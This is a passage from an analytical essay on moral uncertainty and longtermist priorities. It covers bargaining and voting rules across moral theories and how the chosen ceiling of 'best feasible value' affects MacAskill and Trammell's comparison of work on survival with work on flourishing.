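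The parliament picks a future without deciding whether more is at stake under A or B. It doesn't give a fraction of value, because a 60 to 40 vote for one future over another doesn't measure how much better that future is.

Voting rules that assign points come closer to providing a scale. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend such rules for theories that can't be compared, but they say the points are a way to reach a decision, not a measure of how value compares. They also tentatively favour counting only the options available at the time. As with rescaling theories for each choice, which option wins can then depend on which others are available.

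In their example, a manager called Jason is choosing among three job applicants. He has 30 per cent belief in a theory that ranks them A, B, C, 30 per cent in one that ranks them B, C, A, and 40 per cent in one that ranks them C, A, B. Suppose each theory gives two points to its top choice and one to its second. After weighting by belief, C wins with 1.1 points, against 1.0 for A and 0.9 for B. If A withdraws, B beats C by 60 per cent to 40. Similarly, the future we had called the best could lose its place when a different future became impossible. This may be acceptable for a hiring decision, but it makes the winner a poor baseline for measuring loss.

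### Bargaining and its zero

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the vote with a formula that the mathematician John Nash devised for bargaining between people. Let *u* be an option's value on a theory, *d* the value that the theory would get if the bargaining failed, and *p* the person's belief in the theory. The best option is the one with the highest product

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂.

If we multiply every value on B by 100, each product grows by the same factor, so the size of the stakes doesn't affect which option wins. If bargaining failure means extinction and *p* is a half for both theories, the compromise scores √(0.8 × 0.8) = 0.8, and X scores √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. The compromise wins whenever her belief in A is between 20 and 80 per cent.

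Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the product only to choose an option, but we can also compare the scores. X scores 0.3 and the compromise scores 0.8, so X has 37.5 per cent of the compromise's score. We can read this percentage as the probability in a gamble, since a 37.5 per cent chance of the compromise, with extinction otherwise, also scores 0.3.

But the scores aren't a value function. The best future on A and the best future on B both score 0, because each is worthless on the other theory. An even gamble between them scores 0.5, because it is worth 0.5 on each theory. If the scores were a value function, a gamble between two futures that score 0 would also score 0. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accept that their approach violates the independence axiom in this way, and they think its attitude to gambles counts against it. It treats a coin toss between the two extreme futures as no worse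 than a guaranteed 0.5 on both theories, even though the outcome of the toss is certain to be worthless on one of them.

The result also depends on the disagreement point *d*, which serves as the zero for each theory. In bargaining between people, *d* is the outcome if they fail to agree. Moral theories have no such outcome, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several substitutes. One is the lowest value each theory assigns to any available option. Another is the expected value, according to each theory, of a lottery that picks one theory to determine the choice, with chances that match the person's confidence in each theory. They also consider an outside standard, such as doing nothing.

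These choices give very different results in the example. For the last row, suppose the options include a dystopia worth −1 on A and −10,000 on B.

| Zero for the bargaining | Value on A and B | Winner | X's score as a share of the winner's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 and 0 | Compromise | 37.5% |
| Lottery over which theory decides | 0.5 and 0.5 | Compromise | None, since X is worse than the lottery on B |
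| Lowest value among all options | −1 and −10,000 | A's favourite | 97% |

In the last row, B's bargaining position is very weak because it has so much to lose from a failure to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest looking for the lowest values only among options that can't be improved on one theory without a loss on the other. This excludes the dystopia and restores the result in the first row. Bargaining avoids the need to compare stakes across theories, but it requires choosing a zero point for each theory, and they find no uniquely compelling way to do so.

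The result also depends on whether we bargain over choices separately or together. In another of their examples, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a million dollars either to homeless people or to work against human extinction. She gives equal credence to a utilitarian theory, on which the choice about the money matters much more, and a common-sense theory, on which the choice about killing matters much more. If she bargains over each choice separately, she should toss a coin for each, which with their numbers has an expected value of 0 on each theory. If she bargains over both together, she should let the two die and fund the work against extinction, which is worth 9 on each theory.

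Bargaining over an entire future would avoid this problem because no choice is larger. But people choose policies one at a time, and the scores for individual policies need not be consistent with a score for the whole future.

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining is worse than at least one method that adds up values on a common scale. In the published version (2024), they considered it an open question which is better.

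*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores a version in which each theory gets a share of a person's resources in proportion to her belief in it. One proposal in the Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* is that a donor torn between global health and the long-term future should split her donations in the same way, for example 60 to 40.

Splitting the affectable universe between A and B would work well if A were a linear view and B a bounded view with a low limit. A single star system could score 0.8 on B, so the rest of B's share could be traded away, leaving A with almost all of its best feasible value. If both were linear and valued different things, each would reach about half of its best feasible value. Neither case yields an overall fraction, although we could compare a theory's score in a given outcome with the score its own share would have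 secured. X scores 0.9 on A, compared with 0.5 from half the universe, but only 0.1 on B.

### When the phrase is safe

"A tenth of the best feasible value" is well defined if the speaker names a theory that satisfies the axioms. It can also be well defined for someone unsure between theories, if every plausible way of scaling them ranks all prospects, including gambles, in the same order. A ranking of gambles determines the value function apart from its zero and unit, so all the scalings then give the same fraction.

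This could happen if the theories agree about all the futures in question. It very nearly happens if one theory has far more at stake on every plausible scaling. For instance, if A's stakes are at least a hundred times B's, X has between 90 and 90.1 per cent of the best value. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that unbounded views may dominate in roughly this way when all the options are better than extinction.

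People can agree on which future is best and still disagree about what fraction of its value X achieves. The compromise is the best future as long as A's stakes are between a quarter of B's and four times B's, but within those limits X's value ranges from 32.5 to 92.5 per cent of the compromise's. Someone who can't narrow the stakes further should report that range of percentages.

We can say more if a future does well on every theory. A future with at least 80 per cent of the best value on each theory has at least 80 per cent overall, whatever the stakes, because no rival can have more than 100 per cent on any theory. (This ignores the rare futures above the 99.99th percentile.)

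There is no matching guarantee that a future does badly overall if it does badly on every theory. Suppose someone believes equally in ten theories with equal stakes, and the best future on each theory is worthless on the other nine. A future with a tenth of the best value on every theory then averages 0.1, and so does each of those ten futures. If no compromise does better, that future is tied for best overall, even though it loses 90 per cent of the achievable value on all ten theories. If a compromise worth 0.8 on every theory were feasible, the same future would have 12.5 per cent of the best overall value.

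MacAskill's claim that a surviving humanity should expect less than a tenth of the best feasible value doesn't automatically carry over from single theories to a mixture of them. Averaging over theories doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose someone expects 1 per cent of the best feasible value on a linear view and 80 per cent on a bounded one, and believes equally in both. Her average is 40.5 per cent, but this measures the share of value she should expect only if the stakes are equal on both views. If the linear view's stakes were a thousand times larger and the same future were best on both views, she should expect only about 1.1 per cent.

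## How much do practical priorities depend on the baseline?

Someone who has settled on one moral theory, a zero point and a ceiling can use the fraction of value to compare preventing catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics, with improving the future that humanity will have if it survives. MacAskill and Trammell built their S × F model for this comparison, and they conclude that improving the future is at least comparable in priority to preventing catastrophe.

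### Surviving times flourishing

In Forethought's supplement, MacAskill and Trammell set aside everything that happens before 2100, because longtermists think almost all value lies later. Futures in which humanity doesn't survive the century add almost nothing, so the expected value is about the chance of surviving times the expected value if we do. Humanity could also survive this century and die out in a later one. If L is the chance that humanity then lasts for something like a billion years, the expected value is about S × L × F. MacAskill and Trammell assume nothing we do now affects L, so they divide the value of every option by L, which leaves S × F.

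With S at 0.8 and F at 0.1, the expected value is 0.08. Removing all risk this century would raise it to 0.1, a gain of (1 − S)F, or 2 per cent of the best feasible value. Lifting F to the ceiling without changing the risk would raise it to 0.8, a gain of S(1 − F), or 72 per cent. The second gain is 36 times the first, and we can write the ratio as

S/(1 − S) × (1 − F)/F = 4 × 9 = 36.

The ratio is above 1 whenever S is larger than F. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill admits that the argument doesn't work for people who think catastrophe is very likely. Someone who gives humanity a 10 per cent chance of surviving, and expects a tenth of the best achievable value if it survives, gets a ratio of 1.

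### What a higher ceiling does

Suppose we set the ceiling at a future twice as good. Every future is then worth half as large a fraction of the ceiling, so F falls from 0.1 to 0.05. Removing all risk now gains 1 per cent of the ceiling and reaching the ceiling gains 76 per cent. The ratio between these gains rises from 36 to 76, even though the world and our options haven't changed.

The table shows the same change for other estimates. The first, third and fourth rows use values of S and F that MacAskill and Trammell consider reasonable.

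| S | F | Ratio of the two gains | Ratio if the ceiling is twice as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 36 | 76 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 361 | 741 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 9,801 | 19,701 |

Choosing a different percentile can cause a change this large. In the five-factor toy model, the average future has 11 per cent of the value at the 99th percentile and 4.9 per cent of the value at the 99.99th. When S is 0.8, the ratio is about 32 if the 99th percentile is the ceiling and about 78 if the 99.99th is.

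MacAskill and Trammell also compare a one-percentage-point increase in F with the same increase in S. With the original numbers, the increase in F is worth 8 times as much. Doubling the ceiling raises this to 16 times, but only because a percentage point of F then represents twice as large an improvement.

The ratio also depends on estimates of survival, which are claims about the world. MacAskill cites Ord's estimate of a 16 per cent chance of existential catastrophe this century and a survey in which superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, put the risk of extinction at 1 per cent. With F at 0.1, the ratio is about 47 with Ord's figure and 891 if we treat the superforecasters' figure as the whole risk.

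### Two projects

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a reader asked Moorhouse whether longtermists should radically cut their spending on pandemics and nuclear war. We can't answer that from a ratio of 36, because nobody can buy a complete solution to either problem, and people choose between projects that make small differences.

Suppose a foundation can pay for a stockpile of protective equipment that raises S from 0.8 to 0.81. For the same money, it can promote fair rules for sharing out resources in space, which would raise F from 0.1 to 0.102. The gains are

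- **Stockpile:** ΔS × F = 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001
- **Space rules:** S × ΔF = 0.8 × 0.002 = 0.0016

The rules are 1.6 times as valuable as the other project. If we double the ceiling, F is 0.05 and the rules raise it to 0.051. The gains are then 0.0005 for the other project and 0.0008 for the rules, so the ratio is still 1.6. A ceiling k times as high divides both gains by k, so it can't change which project is better.

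We can compare reducing risk with improving the surviving futures without defining a ceiling. Removing all risk raises S from 0.8 to 1, which increases expected value by a quarter, exactly as much as making the average surviving future a quarter better. MacAskill expresses that improvement as raising F from 10 to 12.5 per cent. If the ceiling were twice as high, the same improvement would raise F from 5 to 6.25 per cent, which is still a quarter.

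The same reasoning answers an objection about later centuries. A commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* pointed out that humanity might survive this century and still die out soon afterwards. MacAskill replied that this lowers the value of work on survival and work on flourishing by the same proportion. If L is a half, both gains are half as large. The reply doesn't apply to projects that change L itself, which MacAskill expects to look more like work on flourishing, such as making human decisions wiser.

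Other facts can change the order of the projects. MacAskill and Trammell imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk. On average, F is 10 per cent and the risk is 20 per cent. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95 per cent chance that she lives in the badly run world. The future she has saved is worth only 1.9 per cent of the best on average, so her work is worth about a fifth of what she would estimate using the average F of 10 per cent.

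In this example, the stockpile's gain falls to 0.00019 and the space rules are more than eight times as valuable. A higher ceiling would not undo this change, because it would shrink the 10 and the 1.9 per cent in the same proportion and keep the factor of five between them. One commenter doubted that dangerous worlds are bad in other ways, since competition between companies and countries makes AI riskier but has also driven much of human progress. MacAskill answered that in a well-run world somebody else would probably have prevented the catastrophe anyway. I find this plausible, but nobody has measured the correlation between a world's danger and its other flaws, and the comparison between projects depends on it much more than on the ceiling.

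The ranking of projects is guaranteed to stay the same only if we change the unit and nothing else. If we rescale one moral theory but not another, the ranking can reverse. It can also change if we allow for aliens who would use our resources if we went extinct, because that changes how much worse extinction is than survival.

### How much of the problem can anyone solve?

MacAskill and Trammell know that a problem's size doesn't settle whether to work on it. They use a framework common among effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. It multiplies a problem's scale, its neglectedness (how few resources it already gets) and its tractability (what share of it further resources would solve).

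MacAskill and Trammell guess that the shortfall in flourishing has about 100 times the scale of the risk to survival, and that it is 10 to 100 times more neglected. Survival is less neglected because people badly want not to die. Based on the values the US government uses for reducing risks of death, Americans would pay over a trillion dollars to avoid a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. Hardly anyone is as eager to prevent moral mistakes thousands of years from now. But MacAskill and Trammell also think that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable, and that this roughly cancels out its neglectedness.

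If those two factors cancel, the comparison depends on scale, which in turn depends on the ceiling. This isn't a problem if tractability is also adjusted when the ceiling moves, as it should be. The stockpile in the earlier example removes 5 per cent of the risk to survival whatever the ceiling is, but the space rules remove about 0.22 per cent of the shortfall in flourishing with the original ceiling and about 0.11 per cent with the higher one.

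| | Original ceiling | Ceiling twice as high |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of flourishing compared with survival | 36 | 76 |
| Share of the problem solved, space rules compared with stockpile | 1/22.5 | 1/47.5 |
| Product | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The product of scale and tractability stays the same only if we re-estimate tractability whenever we move the ceiling. Someone who doubles the ceiling but keeps an old guess of "10 to 100 times less tractable" will accidentally make flourishing look about twice as important.

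One of MacAskill and Trammell's arguments is vulnerable to this mistake. They say that tractability usually varies much less than scale or neglectedness. They estimate that a problem ten times less tractable than usual would need about 1,000 times the resources to get a tenth of the way to a solution, and say such problems are uncommon. But the good done by solving a given share of a problem depends on the ceiling, so a modest assumption about tractability becomes extravagant if the ceiling is high enough. If F is 0.1, solving 1 per cent of the problem raises it to 0.109 and makes the average surviving future 9 per cent better. If the ceiling is 100 times as high, F is 0.001, and the same progress makes the average surviving future eleven times as good.

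*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* draws a much stronger conclusion than MacAskill does. If the value of the future is the product of hundreds of factors, the average future might have about 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one. Even extremely intractable work on flourishing would then probably matter more than work on survival.

This argument depends on measuring against the maximum. With 100 independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future has about 10⁻³⁰ of the maximum value. But futures near the maximum almost never happen, so the 99.99th percentile is also tiny, and the average is about a tenth of it. With 200 factors, the average is several hundred thousand times higher than the 99.99th percentile, because nearly all of it comes from futures much rarer than one in 10,000. The same kind of model can therefore give a tiny, moderate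 or very large F, depending on the number of factors and whether the ceiling is the maximum or the 99.99th percentile.

A ceiling can still show that some work has little left to offer. If F were 0.9, the average surviving future could improve by at most about 11 per cent before reaching the ceiling, whereas removing a 20 per cent risk would be a 25 per cent improvement. A low F shows that there is room to improve, but whether anyone can get much closer to the ceiling is a separate question. MacAskill and Trammell expect that if their case fails, it will fail on this question.

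Their doubts are mostly about politics and timing. A single foundation can pay for protective equipment or research on AI safety, but governments have to agree on rules about space or legal rights for AI systems. People may also oppose measures that would help the distant future at their own expense. And new fields take years to develop, so superintelligence may arrive first.

MacAskill and Trammell take hope from the work on AI takeover and engineered pandemics. About ten years ago there was little to fund in either area, and now there are dozens of organisations. I don't think this precedent is strong. We can learn little from two successes about how many similar attempts failed. Both fields could also appeal to people's fear of dying, and MacAskill and Trammell say work on flourishing lacks that appeal.

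### Why MacAskill's estimate moved

According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill estimated F at less than 1 per cent of "what it might be" in *What We Owe the Future*, later raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent, and then settled on 5 to 10 per cent. If S is 0.8, the ratio of the two gains is at least 396 for the first estimate, about 36 for the second, and between 36 and 76 for the third.

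The arguments that moved him are mostly about what people will do. One concerns trade between people with different values. A millionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar could buy most of them, because most of their owners would rather have the money. Similarly, a minority who care about the overall good might get much of what they want by trading with people who care more about other things.

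Another argument is that very rich people run out of things to buy for themselves and so give more away. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this one less convincing. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn roughly $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, but they give about $50 billion a year to charity.

These are reasons to expect a better future, so they raise the numerator of F = f/f*, where f is the expected value of a surviving future and f* is the ceiling. They may also raise the ceiling, since trade would make the very best futures more likely too. But the book's phrase "what it might be" is vaguer than a 99.99th percentile. If it meant the best possible future, part of the rise in F comes from using a lower ceiling.

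If an estimate of the average future rises from 1 to 10 per cent of the best achievable value, the effect on priorities depends on how much of the rise comes from a lower estimate of that best value and how much from a better average future. If the whole rise comes from lowering the best achievable value, no choice between projects should change. If the average future is really ten times as good as previously thought, then preventing extinction is ten times as valuable, and so is a project that makes every surviving future 2 per cent better. But a project that adds a fixed amount, such as securing one more galaxy for good uses, is worth the same as before, so it becomes less valuable relative to work on survival.

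A change of moral view can also change F. Someone who switched from a linear view to a bounded one might raise her estimate of F from 1 to 80 per cent without changing any prediction about what people will do. She would have good reason to reconsider her priorities, because her view of how much better one future is than another would have changed.

### The missing mood

The "missing mood" that Moorhouse acknowledged in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* comes from how the fractions sound. He says a future with 10⁻⁵ of the best feasible value seems "barren" and "hollow", but its joy, freedom and discovery would be real and might dwarf all the good that people have enjoyed so far.

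In Forethought's announcement of the series, MacAskill compares rich countries today to Cockaigne, a land of endless food and youth in medieval myth. A medieval peasant might think we live there, yet our societies are far from perfect. He concludes that "it's the fraction of value achieved that matters".

I think that conclusion is too strong. To choose between projects, we need to know how differences in value compare in size, and fractions of the ceiling are only one way to express this. We could just as well use the present world or common-sense utopia as the unit. The table does this for the stockpile and the space rules, assuming that prolonging the present world would be worth 0.00001 of the best feasible future and that common-sense utopia would be worth 0.0001.

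| What counts as 1 | Average surviving future | Stockpile | Space rules | Reaching the ceiling compared with removing all risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0016 | 36 |
| A future twice as good | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.0008 | 76 |
| Present world, prolonged | 10,000 | 100 | 160 | Needs a ceiling |
| Common-sense utopia | 1,000 | 10 | 16 | Needs a ceiling |

The last two rows fit Moorhouse's point better. An average surviving future sounds poor when described as a tenth as good as the best, but it is also 10,000 times as good as prolonging the present, and losing it would be a disaster on either description. Someone who still thinks that common-sense utopia must be worth more than 0.0001 disagrees about which gambles are worth taking, so they need a different value function rather than a new unit.

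The present world has a serious drawback as a unit of value. MacAskill's chart of possible futures places it slightly above zero, but he counts only human lives there. If the suffering of farmed animals outweighs the gains to humans, the present world has a negative value, and dividing by it would give every good future a negative value too. If the two nearly balance, small changes in our estimate of animal suffering would greatly change every other number.

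Common-sense utopia avoids this, because almost everyone agrees that it would be better than extinction. Using it as the baseline would let people compare a stockpile with a treaty without first estimating a one-in-10,000 future. They would still have to agree on how many common-sense utopias the average surviving future is worth. In the table that number is 1,000, but on a bounded view where common-sense utopia has 0.8 of the best feasible value, no feasible future could be worth more than 1.25 common-sense utopias.
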